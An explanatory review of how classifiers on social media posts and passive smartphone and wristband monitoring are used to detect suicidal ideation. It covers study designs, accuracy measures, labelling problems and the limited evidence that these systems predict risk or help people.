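# Detecting suicidal thoughts online: proactive flagging on social media and passive smartphone monitoring

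## Two ways of looking for people at risk of suicide

Suicidal ideation means thinking about, wishing for or planning one's own death. Researchers and companies have built two kinds of software to find people who have such thoughts. Proactive detection systems scan social media posts, searches or chats, pick out people who seem suicidal, and contact them, their families or the police without anyone having asked for help. Passive smartphone monitoring collects data such as location, movement and sleep from the phones or wristbands of people who have usually agreed to it, and looks for signs that suicidal thoughts are rising. Both produce an estimate, and then either a person decides how to respond or an automatic rule determines the response.

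### Why anyone looks

Suicidal thoughts are common, and many people who have them receive no mental health treatment. In the United States, 13.9 million adults (5.3%) had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, as did 10.3% of adolescents aged 12 to 17, according to the national survey run by the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026). SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that 50.3% of such adults received mental health treatment in 2024. The share was 42.6% among men and 26.1% among people without health insurance. These figures overstate treatment for suicidal thoughts because they include treatment for any emotional or behavioural problem.

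*An exploration of suicidal ideation and attempts, and care use* reports a similar pattern in a Belgian population survey, though only 103 respondents reported suicidal ideation. Of these, about 28% of men and 60% of women had sought help. *Identifying distinct service use phenotypes across levels of suicidality and self-harm* cites earlier research on people who died by suicide, more than two-thirds of whom had not seen a mental health service during their last year of life.

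Reaching out to people can remove only some of the obstacles to treatment. SAMHSA found that among Americans who felt an unmet need for mental health treatment, whether or not they were suicidal, 72.9% thought they should have been able to cope on their own, 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it. A message that names a clinic helps people who do not know where to go, but it does not lower the cost of treatment.

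The other reason to look is that suicidal thoughts may come and go within a day, so a doctor who asks about them once a month can miss them. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had such thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, the participants answered short surveys on their phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment (EMA). Some surveys came hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. The intent to act passed more quickly than the desire to die. A person's current intent helped to predict later intent for two to three hours, while current desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours. The estimated durations depend heavily on how often researchers ask. The average period of severe desire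 was 9.5 hours when measured by surveys hours apart, but 1.4 hours when measured by surveys ten minutes apart.

Suicidal thoughts don't fluctuate so much in everyone. Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, questioned 51 adolescents in German psychiatric hospitals seven times a day for a week. Changes within the same person accounted for 42% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between people for the other 58%. Some participants' ratings barely changed, and jumps of more than four points on a scale from 2 to 10 made up about 2% of measurements. Knowing who tends to have suicidal thoughts was therefore somewhat more informative than knowing when they occur, at least in this group, from which the hospitals had excluded patients at acute risk.

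People also forget or deny suicidal thoughts that have passed. Shin, Gratch and Cha (2025), in *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, identified 48 adolescents who had reported some suicidal thoughts during two weeks of phone surveys. When asked afterwards about the same two weeks, between 35% and 41% said they had had none. Those adolescents had milder and less frequent thoughts than the rest, so a single question seems to miss mild cases more often than severe ones.

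### From signal to response

In both designs, software collects a signal and converts it into a score. A score above a chosen threshold produces a flag, a person reviews the flag, and somebody responds. The following example shows how each design would work for Lena, an invented 24-year-old.

Lena writes on a social network that she is tired of being alive. A classifier, a program that sorts texts or people into categories (here, at risk or not at risk), gives her post a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's staff have set the threshold at 0.70, so the system flags the post. Ten minutes later, a moderator reads it alongside her earlier posts, decides that she means it, and sends her a helpline number with an offer to talk. If the moderator had thought she was in immediate danger, the network might have alerted the police, who would then have carried out a welfare check, a visit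 to see whether a person is safe. Lena didn't ask for any of this, and she may not have known that anyone was scanning her posts.

Supportiv, an American company that runs anonymous group chats, has described a working system of this kind. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), all current or former employees, analysed 169,181 chats from 2024. A classifier read the messages and flagged possible suicidal thoughts to a human moderator, who asked the user directly about suicidal intent about 71 seconds later. If the user confirmed it or could not confirm being safe, the screen switched to a list of crisis services. The company collects no names, so the moderator could not contact the user's relatives.

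Other programmes shorten or reorder the steps. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) messaged everyone their classifier flagged on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, and brought in counsellors when somebody replied.

Now suppose that Lena has never posted anything and has just left a psychiatric hospital after treatment for suicidal thoughts. A researcher explains a monitoring study, she signs a consent form, and an app begins to record her movements, her location and when her screen is on. In the third week, the data show three short nights and no trips away from home. A model trained on data from earlier patients and from Lena's first two weeks estimates a 40% chance that she will have suicidal thoughts tomorrow, compared with her usual 15%. This is above the study's 35% threshold, so the system flags her. A nurse sees the flag in the morning,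 checks that the phone wasn't just lying in a drawer, and calls Lena, who knows the reason for the call.

Many studies monitor patients but do not call them when risk appears. In *SIMON*, Sels, Homan and colleagues (2021) planned to follow 100 patients for four weeks after they left a Zurich hospital. One app asked questions five times a day. A second ran in the background and took a location reading every three minutes or 150 metres, scanned for nearby Bluetooth devices every five minutes as a rough measure of social contact, and logged movement, light, noise and screen use. The researchers chose not to respond to risk as it appeared because there were no agreed criteria for acute risk, phones uploaded their data only over Wi-Fi, and nobody would be watching overnight. Instead, patients had an emergency button with three helpline numbers, and they could join only if a doctor or therapist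 was looking after them.

| | Proactive flagging online | Passive smartphone monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Anyone who writes in the place the software scans | Enrolled participants, often patients with recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt |
| Whether they agreed | Often not to this use specifically; at most they accepted general terms | Usually yes, through a consent form, with a right to leave |
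| What is read | Posts, comments, searches or chat messages | Movement, location, sleep, heart rate and phone use, often alongside momentary surveys |
| How far ahead the system looks | Mostly at the present: does this text show risk now? | From the next few hours to the next week; some studies look three months ahead |
| Who receives the flag | A moderator or counsellor, who may alert relatives or the police | Nobody during many studies; in others, a clinician on call |

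The right-hand column describes research more than routine care. Büscher, Winkler and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts*, found eleven studies that tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour from phones or wearables, with between 25 and 2,881 participants each. More than half of the studies recruited people already in treatment. Monitoring these patients can catch a relapse, but it does not reach people who have never seen a clinician, whom the online systems try to reach.

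### Three meanings of "passive"

Passive sensing means collecting data from a phone or wearable without any effort by its owner. Büscher and colleagues contrast it with momentary surveys, which people have to answer several times a day and can find tiring. "Passive" refers only to the owner's effort, so the term applies whether or not anyone acts on the data.

Writers on suicide prevention also call services "passive" when they wait for people to come forward. Liu and colleagues use the term for screening in schools and doctors' surgeries, and contrast this with a proactive approach in which the programme finds suicidal people and offers them help.

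*Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* (Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues, 2026) defines passive ideation as a wish to be dead without explicit thoughts of killing oneself, and therefore without a plan. Active ideation covers any thought of ending one's own life, from a vague idea to a plan with intent. Passive ideation is usually less severe, but research has also linked it to later suicide attempts.

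Studies define passive and active suicidal ideation differently, so two systems that are both reported to detect active ideation may be flagging different people. Kentopp and colleagues counted a wish to be dead as passive, but in the questionnaire that Großmann and colleagues used, agreeing that one wants to die added to the active score. At Supportiv, users who talked about suicide but denied wanting to end their lives at that moment were classed as passive. Clinicians also disagree. In *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage*, some primary care staff took "active" to require a plan, while others took it to mean that the thoughts were recent, or that they were about killing oneself rather than death in general.

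The study by Kentopp and colleagues involved only one of the three meanings of "passive". They followed 78 adolescents for four weeks after a psychiatric hospital stay and predicted passive ideation, but they did not use passive sensing, since the participants filled in a survey every evening. Clinicians on call read the answers and, without waiting for a request for help, contacted any participant who reported an attempt, or ideation with intent or a plan.

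That last arrangement is proactive detection by phone, with the participants' consent. Shin and colleagues similarly had a psychologist call adolescents whose answers suggested imminent danger, and tell a parent if the risk did not subside. The two designs can also use the same kind of data. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, researchers passively collected the messages and searches that adolescents typed on their phones, and an online flagging system would scan similar text. The two designs are best understood as common combinations of choices about consent, data and response, and a system can mix choices from both.

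### A statement, a thought, an attempt, a death

Researchers use "detecting suicide risk" to describe several different tasks. A classifier may recognise texts that human readers judge to express suicidal thoughts, identify people who currently have suicidal thoughts, or predict suicide attempts or deaths. Success at one of these tasks does not show that a classifier can do another.

What a person writes does not reliably show whether they are having suicidal thoughts. In the keyboard study, coders judged that 14.5% of the suicide-related entries genuinely expressed the writer's own current suicidal thoughts and 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration. Adolescents with current suicidal thoughts typed such language more often than others, but a program that found every suicidal phrase would still flag many people who did not mean it. It would also miss everyone who has suicidal thoughts but doesn't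 write about them.

Most people with suicidal ideation do not attempt suicide in the same year. In 2025, 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide. SAMHSA counted 4.9 million who made a plan and 2.3 million who attempted suicide, about one for every six with serious thoughts. According to Büscher and colleagues, there are roughly 25 attempts for each death in the United States. Even a system that perfectly identified everyone with ideation would not show which of them were going to act on it.

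Rarity also limits what researchers can study. Only one of the eleven prediction studies in that review counted recorded events, and it combined suicide attempts with emergency visits for psychiatric assessment. The others used questionnaires or interviews about suicidal thoughts, and some of these measures combined thoughts and behaviour into a single score. Büscher and colleagues advise measuring thoughts and behaviour separately because they probably follow different courses over time. A combined score can rise because a person thinks about suicide more often or because they once made an attempt, and these situations call for different responses.

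### How to read an accuracy score

If a system scores 100 people and 20 of them currently have suicidal thoughts, the base rate (the share of the group that has the condition) is 20%. The table shows the results for this example at one threshold.

| | Has current ideation | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20 (80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 72 of 80 (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 16 of 24 (67%). Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

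A moderator working through a queue of flags needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged person really is suicidal. It falls when suicidal thoughts are rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can make a system look better than it is. Here it is 88%, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right 80% of the time.

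All these figures change with the threshold. If the staff lower it, the system might catch 18 of the 20 people with ideation while wrongly flagging 24 of the 80 others. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 70%, and positive predictive value drops to 43%, since only 18 of the 42 flags are now correct. The software is no better or worse than before, but it misses two fewer people and produces 16 more false flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows a flag, because wrongly sending someone a police officer does much more harm than wrongly sending them a helpline number.

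The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the scores across every possible threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with ideation has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The 20 cases and 80 non-cases form 1,600 pairs of one case and one non-case, and if the case scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC alone does not show how many flags will be false, because that also depends on the base rate and the threshold staff choose.

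Studies also differ in what they count. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier to sort comments, and one user could write several. Kentopp and colleagues tested predictions on 1,546 days from 77 adolescents. A sensitivity of 80% can therefore mean that a system detects 80% of suicidal comments, of suicidal people, or of days on which somebody had suicidal thoughts.

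## Studies that classify social media posts

Researchers usually test flagging, the first step of proactive detection, on stored posts. They label which posts count as suicidal, train a classifier on some of the posts, and compare its output with the labels on the rest. Scores range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, and much of that variation seems to come from how researchers decide what a true case is.

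### How researchers build such a study

*Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a shared task, a competition in which the organisers give every team the same labelled posts and rank their programs. The posts came from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Trained annotators sorted 1,635 posts from 153 users into four levels: no explicit mention of suicide (37%), explicit suicidal thoughts without a plan (32%), suicidal thoughts with a plan or self-harm (24%), and a recent or past attempt (7%). The organisers withheld the labels of another 378 posts from 36 other users for the final ranking.

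A classifier can do well on the posts it was trained on by memorising them, so a fair test must use posts it has not seen. Feng and colleagues divided the labelled posts into five parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They kept all of a user's posts in the same part. Otherwise, a classifier trained on eight of someone's posts about a past attempt might recognise a ninth by its style or story, which would not help it classify posts by new users.

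How a method is tested can determine whether it appears to work at all. Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, re-examined leading methods for tracking mental health over time. When they tested the methods as a real service would use them, the results were barely better than those of the simplest baselines.

The difficulty of the task also depends on the comparison posts. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) offers 37,821 posts from r/SuicideWatch and other communities, including one about geopolitics, whose posts are easy to tell apart from despairing messages. Ramírez-Cifuentes, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation on Social Media*, set a harder test with Spanish tweets. They compared people at risk with random users, and also with users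 who wrote about suicide but did not seem suicidal themselves. However, they left out the 200 of 1,200 users whom the first clinician found doubtful, and kept only at-risk users on whom three annotators agreed. These exclusions give clean labels, but a working system also has to score the doubtful users.

Many of these studies report F1, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity):

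F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 0.73. When there are several categories, a weighted F1 averages their scores in proportion to the size of each category. F1 does not count the posts that a classifier correctly does not flag, and it is usually higher when suicidal posts make up a large share of the test set.

### From word counts to language models

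Early classifiers counted words. In *Assessing Suicide Risk and Emotional Distress in Chinese Social Media* (2017), Cheng, Li and colleagues used a dictionary that sorts 7,450 Chinese words into 71 categories, such as pronouns, verbs and words about work. They calculated the percentage of each Weibo user's words that fell into each category and trained a classifier on those percentages. The method needs little computing power and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context, so a word about dying counts the same in a news report, a joke or a confession.

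Newer classifiers are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. The model represents each word differently depending on the sentence around it. Researchers either train the model further on labelled posts (fine-tuning) or give a large model written instructions without training it further.

Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, tested classifiers on 231,998 Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, a general forum for adolescents. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached an F1 of 97.4%. The researchers then kept BERT's classifications only for short posts where its confidence was high, roughly two-thirds of the total, and sent the rest to a second stage. One version of that stage raised F1 to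 98.0% by using several statistical models to classify posts from features that a large language model had extracted, such as the level of distress or a hint of farewell.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which was given only instructions, did worse, and its results depended heavily on how they were worded. When told to flag even subtle signs, it caught 99.98% of the suicide-forum posts, but its F1 was 71%, which implies that about 45% of its flags were wrong. When told to judge as a balanced expert, it caught 85%, with an F1 of 85%. Later models may well score higher, but someone would still have to decide how faint a sign should trigger a flag, and the instructions would set that threshold.

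Song and colleagues also tested the systems on 1,605 posts that a language model had written to express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The two-stage system scored 99.7%, while GPT-5 with the expert instructions flagged only 52%. Because every post was suicidal, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5, a freely downloadable language model. They froze the original model and trained a small set of additional weights, which takes far less memory than training the whole model. Each fine-tuned model estimates the probability that a post belongs to each of the four risk levels. The team averaged the probabilities from ten models and chose the level with the highest average. The weighted F1, estimated on users whom the models had not seen, was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a smaller, older kind of language model.

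A single post often lacks the context needed to judge it. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested language models on Chinese group chats. Most models' F1 scores fell more when the researchers removed the conversation around a suspicious message than when they masked the words related to suicide. Showing the models a few expert-checked examples at each risk level reduced false flags.

Shared tasks have also moved from single judgements to change over time. CLPsych, a series of workshops on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, ran a task in 2019 on grading suicide risk from Reddit posts. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) reports that the task's data set covers 934 annotated users, chosen from 11,129 after users with fewer than ten posts were excluded. For the 2025 task, the organisers supplied the posting histories of 30 Reddit users, 343 posts in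 all, with marked passages, wellbeing scores and summaries, according to *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025).

In 2026 the teams had to identify a writer's dominant state of mind in each post and find the moments when it changed. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, had three language models vote on the state of mind. They came first in one part of the state-of-mind task and fourth at finding the moments of change. These tasks are closer to practice than assigning a single risk grade, because a counsellor would want to know whether somebody is getting worse. The data sets are small, though, and *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) attributes the limited scale of psychological data to privacy concerns and ethical constraints.

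### What counts as a true case

The easiest way to label posts is by the forum they appeared in, which gave Song and colleagues more than 230,000 labelled posts without anyone having to read them. But the annotators whose labels Feng and colleagues used found no explicit mention of suicide in 37% of posts from the same suicide forum, and adolescents on r/teenagers may write about suicidal thoughts too. A classifier trained on forum labels learns to tell the two forums apart. Some of GPT-5's apparent errors may also have been reasonable classifications of mislabelled posts. According to *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025), forum membership and self-declared diagnoses have poor external validity, meaning that they agree badly with independent measures of the same condition.

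Human readers can remove many of those mistakes. For *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* (2020), Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues searched Twitter for people writing about suicide, and a psychiatrist judged which tweets expressed the writers' own suicidal thoughts. The researchers then tried to predict those tweets from the same people's earlier tweets. Small neural networks scored each earlier tweet for loneliness, hopelessness, insomnia and similar states, and a second model combined the scores.

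The test group contained 277 people who had posted suicidal tweets and about 3,000 who had not. The AUC was 0.88 overall and 0.80 for people who had posted only one suicidal tweet. The lower figure is more relevant to a system meant to identify people the first time they are suicidal. Among people with several such tweets, traces of earlier episodes may have made later ones easier to predict. The label also depends entirely on what people chose to write, so comparison users who had suicidal thoughts but never tweeted about them counted as non-cases.

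Cheng and colleagues surveyed 974 adult Weibo users and, with their consent, downloaded their public posts from the previous 12 months. Of these users, 190 scored as being at high risk of suicide on a standard scale. The word-count classifier could not tell them from the others (AUC 0.48). It did slightly better (AUC 0.61) among the 117 respondents who said they had told others on Weibo that they wanted to kill themselves. They might have done so in private messages, which the classifier had no access to. Of the 190 people at high risk, 139 said they had made no such statement on Weibo in the past year.

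In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) used a language model to analyse 83,292 Facebook posts by 1,002 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On a clinical questionnaire, 361 of them reported at least a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts. A model trained to predict suicide risk directly from the posts had an AUC of 0.62. A second model, which also predicted personality, loneliness, worry, depression and anxiety as intermediate steps, had an AUC of 0.75. Training it required questionnaire answers about these traits, but in the test it received only the posts. For the smaller group who had considered how they would act, intended to act or made a plan, the first model had an AUC of 0.63 and the second 0.70.

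Most of the posts that helped identify people at risk were not about suicide. Ophir and colleagues searched for three suicide-related words in the posts of 33 at-risk people whom the second model had correctly identified. The words appeared 72 times, but only once in a message that was really about suicide. These people more typically swore, complained about pain and used words for sadness, while those whom the model correctly left unflagged wrote more about family, celebrations and religion.

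A clinical examination can establish a diagnosis without relying on posts or a self-completed form. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) studied 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia through structured interviews, and 55 healthy volunteers. A model trained on four-fifths of these people had an AUC of 0.82 on the other 29. But schizophrenia is a lasting condition, and suicidal thoughts can pass within hours. A diagnosis in a medical record would be weak evidence of whether somebody was suicidal when they wrote a particular post, and people who never see a clinician have no such record.

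| What counts as a true case | Study | Sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post appeared in a suicide forum | Song and colleagues | 231,998 posts | F1 0.98 |
| Annotators graded the post | Feng and colleagues | 1,635 posts by 153 users | Weighted F1 0.84 |
| A psychiatrist judged a later tweet to be suicidal | Roy and colleagues | 277 cases, about 3,000 others | AUC 0.88 |
| The author's questionnaire | Ophir and colleagues | 1,002 users | AUC 0.62 to 0.75 |
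| The author's questionnaire | Cheng and colleagues | 974 users | AUC 0.48 |
| Clinical interview, for schizophrenia | Ernala and colleagues | 143 users, 29 of them in the test | AUC 0.82 |

Scores are lower where the label comes from the poster's own account of suicidal thoughts, but this is not a controlled comparison. The studies report different measures (F1 and AUC), some score posts while others score people, and a language model from 2026 might find more in the Weibo posts than word counts did in 2017. Testing one model against two different labels provides stronger evidence.

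### The same model on a new test

Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues (2024) tested Roy's model this way in *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media*. They compared its scores with answers to a survey question about suicidal thoughts from 159 Canadian students and 307 participants in a national survey about COVID-19. The same research group had built the model, but the participants were new. Higher scores were modestly associated with more suicidal thinking, mainly among people who tweeted often. Too few people reported severe suicidal thoughts to calculate a reliable AUC.

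That analysis has further weaknesses. Each survey measured suicidal thoughts with a single question, and the researchers tried many time windows without correcting for the number of tests. The model's scores were associated with perceived stress but not with depression or anxiety, so it may partly be detecting stress. When people answered the survey again within two weeks, changes in their model scores correlated only weakly with changes in their suicidal thoughts (0.27). Although the model predicted suicidal tweets with an AUC of 0.88, how well it predicts which people are suicidal remains uncertain.

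Ernala and colleagues found a much steeper fall. Besides the model based on patients, they trained three models on substitute labels from Twitter. The cases in the first were people who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, in the second people who said they had the diagnosis, and in the third only those whose statements clinicians judged to be genuine. These models had AUCs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85 on data labelled the same way as their training data, but 0.20, 0.38 and 0.51 on the 29 clinically assessed people.

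An AUC of 0.20 means that in 80% of pairs the model ranked the healthy person above the patient. The label that had looked best, whether someone followed the organisation, gave the worst result. Professionals, carers and campaigners also follow such accounts, and the model had learned the vocabulary of mental health awareness and flagged a healthy volunteer who wrote about mental health. The exact figures are uncertain because the study included only 29 people. The change of platform probably accounts for some of the fall, since the three models were trained on Twitter posts and 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook.

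Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained language models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, then tested them on other platforms. On posts from the same collection as the training data, the AUC was about 0.98. For the three models that had not previously been trained on the test material, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter. The new posts were far shorter and had emotion labels, which the researchers converted, for example by counting anger as stress. The drop therefore reflects a change in how cases were defined as well as a change of platform. Further training on a few hundred posts from the new platform raised the AUC by 0.22 on average, which suggests that a social network should label some of its own posts before relying on a classifier built elsewhere.

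The signals also vary by language. Several studies of English text have linked frequent use of "I" and "me" to suicide risk, but Cheng and colleagues found no such link in Chinese posts. To find Spanish-speaking users, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues had 500 post titles from r/SuicideWatch translated. Clinicians then adapted or discarded phrases until 110 search terms remained. Neither team tested a classifier trained in one language on posts in another, so their work does not show how much accuracy such a classifier would lose.

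There is little evidence on how well these models work for different groups of people. Roy's model performed about equally well for men (AUC 0.88) and women (0.85), but its performance declined with age between 20 and 45. Software had estimated the users' age and sex from their profiles, and the researchers had no information about race or ethnicity, so they could not tell which groups the model would work poorly for.

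Giving a more capable model more text may not be enough to reveal how the writer feels. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, gave ten language models about 2.4 million private Instagram messages from 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The models had to predict the adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires. They did better on events that show up in messages, such as discrimination or bad experiences with peers, than on how the adolescents felt about their relationships. They often took a supportive message as evidence that its recipient felt supported, even when the recipient had reported otherwise. Some predictions were close to the reported scores but did not show which adolescents had more difficulties than others. None of the questionnaires measured suicidal thoughts, but a wish to die is also private, and messages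 may not reveal it.

### Where classifiers go wrong

Many false flags come from people who mention suicide or death without being suicidal. Roy's search returned prevention campaigns, comments on celebrity deaths and chatter about a film with "suicide" in its title. The researchers ignored one common phrase about wanting to die, because people use it when they are embarrassed. In one post that Ophir and colleagues collected, someone complained that "my back is killing me". Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues had a clinician read the tweets of 1,200 users who had each matched their search phrases at least twice. The clinician judged only 115 (10%) to be at risk and 885 (74%) not to be, often because they were passing on news, giving opinions or treating suicide as trivial.

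False flags were much rarer in a place where people go to express despair. In *Characteristics of High Suicide Risk Messages From Users of a Social Network*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied comments under the last Weibo post of a woman who had died by suicide. Software had graded 5,760 comments as high risk, and 327 of them (6%) expressed no definite suicidal thoughts. In one of these, the writer told others that some things in life were still worth cherishing. The two teams used different software and different definitions, but the setting probably explains much of the difference.

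Lyrics, quotations and expressions of grief are also hard to classify, because someone who posts a line from a song, repeats a dead friend's last message or writes to that friend on an anniversary may use the same words as a person in danger. A human reader would look for the name of the song or the earlier messages, but a classifier that receives one post at a time has neither. Results from Chinese group chats suggest that this missing context matters.

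Habits of speech can lead a classifier to flag people wrongly or to miss those at risk. Swearing was typical of the at-risk people whom Ophir's model identified, and it was more common in the suicidal posts in the Reddit benchmark. One of Ernala's models instead treated swearing as a sign of health and missed a patient who swore a lot. How much people swear also varies with age, region and dialect, so a classifier that gives weight to swearing may flag some groups too often and overlook others. Researchers need to report errors separately for each group to show how large this effect is.

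Classifiers also miss people who post little or nothing. After removing suspicious and inattentive respondents, Ophir and colleagues had 1,985 participants. They then excluded about half of them, 335 because they had posted nothing on Facebook and 648 because they had posted fewer than ten times in a year. If a classifier finds 80% of at-risk people who post enough, but half of all at-risk people post too little for it to work, it finds only 40% of the people at risk, although its published sensitivity would be 80%. Other people post often but never mention how they feel. One of the patients Ernala's models missed wrote mainly about travel and hobbies.

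### Lead time, ordinary streams and benefit

Classifying stored posts does not measure how much warning a system would give. Roy and colleagues came closest to measuring this, because they used only tweets written at least a day before the suicidal one. But they predicted when somebody would mention suicidal thoughts, which may have begun weeks earlier. The AUC also stayed at about 0.8 when they started from a random day in the previous four months, so the average score seems better at predicting who will eventually write such a tweet than when they will write it.

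The researchers tried to improve the timing of predictions by comparing how often each person posted high-scoring tweets with that person's usual rate. When the rate rose above normal, the odds of a suicidal tweet in the following days were up to 6.7 times as high. They also examined the accounts of nine celebrities who had died by suicide and found a typical peak about 20 days before death. The sample was very small, and the analysis did not show how often similar peaks occur in people who stay alive.

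These data sets also differ from what a network's software would scan. Half of the posts that Song and colleagues used came from a suicide forum, as did all the posts in the task that Feng and colleagues entered. Suicidal posts are much rarer in an ordinary stream, which lowers a classifier's positive predictive value. To measure its performance on such a stream, researchers would have to draw posts at random and also check the ones it had not flagged, which might mean reading thousands of posts to find one case. Cheng and colleagues avoided part of the problem by surveying general Weibo users without adding suicidal people, and their classifier did no better than chance.

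A classification score also cannot show that anyone is better off. Ophir and colleagues sent a list of mental health services to participants at risk, but they identified them from questionnaire answers rather than a model's flags. Kaminsky and colleagues tracked users' risk scores for three weeks after 471 suicidal tweets. Scores fell after the 63 tweets that received a reply within 72 hours and showed no clear change after the 408 that did not. However, people who get replies may have more friends to begin with, and the researchers measured improvement with their own model's scores rather than by asking users how they felt.

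## Studies that follow people through their phones

In phone studies, volunteers, usually patients with recent suicidal thoughts, keep a monitoring app on their phones or wear a wristband for weeks or months. Unlike most stored posts, these data come with a record of how people felt at the time. Surveys, interviews or medical records show when suicidal thoughts or attempts occurred, so researchers can check whether a change in behaviour came first. Data on movement, sleep and heart rate have so far added little to what people report when asked. What appears on the screen seems to be more informative, but most of it helps show who has suicidal thoughts rather than when they have them.

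### How a phone cohort works

In *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts*, Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues (2025) followed 186 adolescents from the New York and Pittsburgh areas for six months. All had a mood, anxiety or substance use disorder, and many had recently had suicidal thoughts. An app on their own phones recorded their location. The software counted the place where the phone spent the most time between 2 and 6 a.m. as home, and calculated how long each adolescent stayed there each day, how far they travelled, and how evenly they divided their time between places.

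Every Wednesday, the adolescents reported in the app how often they had thought of killing themselves in the past week. Staff interviewed them after one, three and six months and recorded the dates of any suicide attempts (including ones the person broke off), emergency visits because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and psychiatric hospital stays. The researchers tested whether a week of unusual movement preceded a week with suicidal thoughts or one of these events.

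Other studies use the same design but collect different signals. The number of hours a phone lies still at night gives a rough estimate of time in bed. Wristbands record steps, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

The source of a study's data on suicidal thoughts and attempts limits what the study can show. A momentary survey can record a thought that lasts an hour, but only if the person answers. Medical records do not require a response, but they miss thoughts that a patient never mentioned and attempts that did not lead to hospital care.

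The way researchers test a model matters just as much, because a model can predict well for the people in its training data but poorly for new people. Testing it on later weeks from the same people resembles using it in a clinic that has monitored a patient for some time, while testing it on new people resembles using it on a new patient's first day.

### Movement, sleep and heart rate

Büscher and colleagues reviewed eleven prediction studies. Four tested whether passive data improved on participants' self-reports, and three of those found no improvement.

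Czyz and colleagues made the most direct comparison between passive monitoring and surveys. They followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after they visited an emergency department while acutely suicidal. Participants answered up to four surveys a day and wore a wristband that measured sleep, steps and resting heart rate. The wristband data alone predicted next-day suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The survey answers alone had an AUC of 0.84, and so did the two combined.

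Horwitz and colleagues studied a much larger and healthier group, first-year medical residents in the United States, during their first three months of work. Among 2,881 residents, a model that used background and clinical information collected at the start of the study had an AUC of 0.735. Adding sleep, activity and heart rate raised it to 0.739. In a later cohort of 2,459 residents, daily mood ratings alone gave an AUC of 0.74, which fell to 0.70 when the researchers added passive data, perhaps because the model learned chance patterns in the extra data.

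The exception was a study by Kleiman and colleagues, who measured skin conductance in 25 psychiatric inpatients during their hospital stay and for 28 days afterwards. Adding this signal to patients' reports of their feelings improved seven of eight models of how severe suicidal thoughts were, but worsened seven of eight models of whether the thoughts were present. A monitoring system would need to estimate both, and 25 patients are too few to establish why the results differ.

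Surveys have an advantage in these comparisons because they can include questions about the outcome being predicted. Kentopp and colleagues predicted next-day passive ideation without sensors, with an AUC of 0.90. Their most useful predictors were how often and for how long an adolescent had wished to be dead over the previous seven days.

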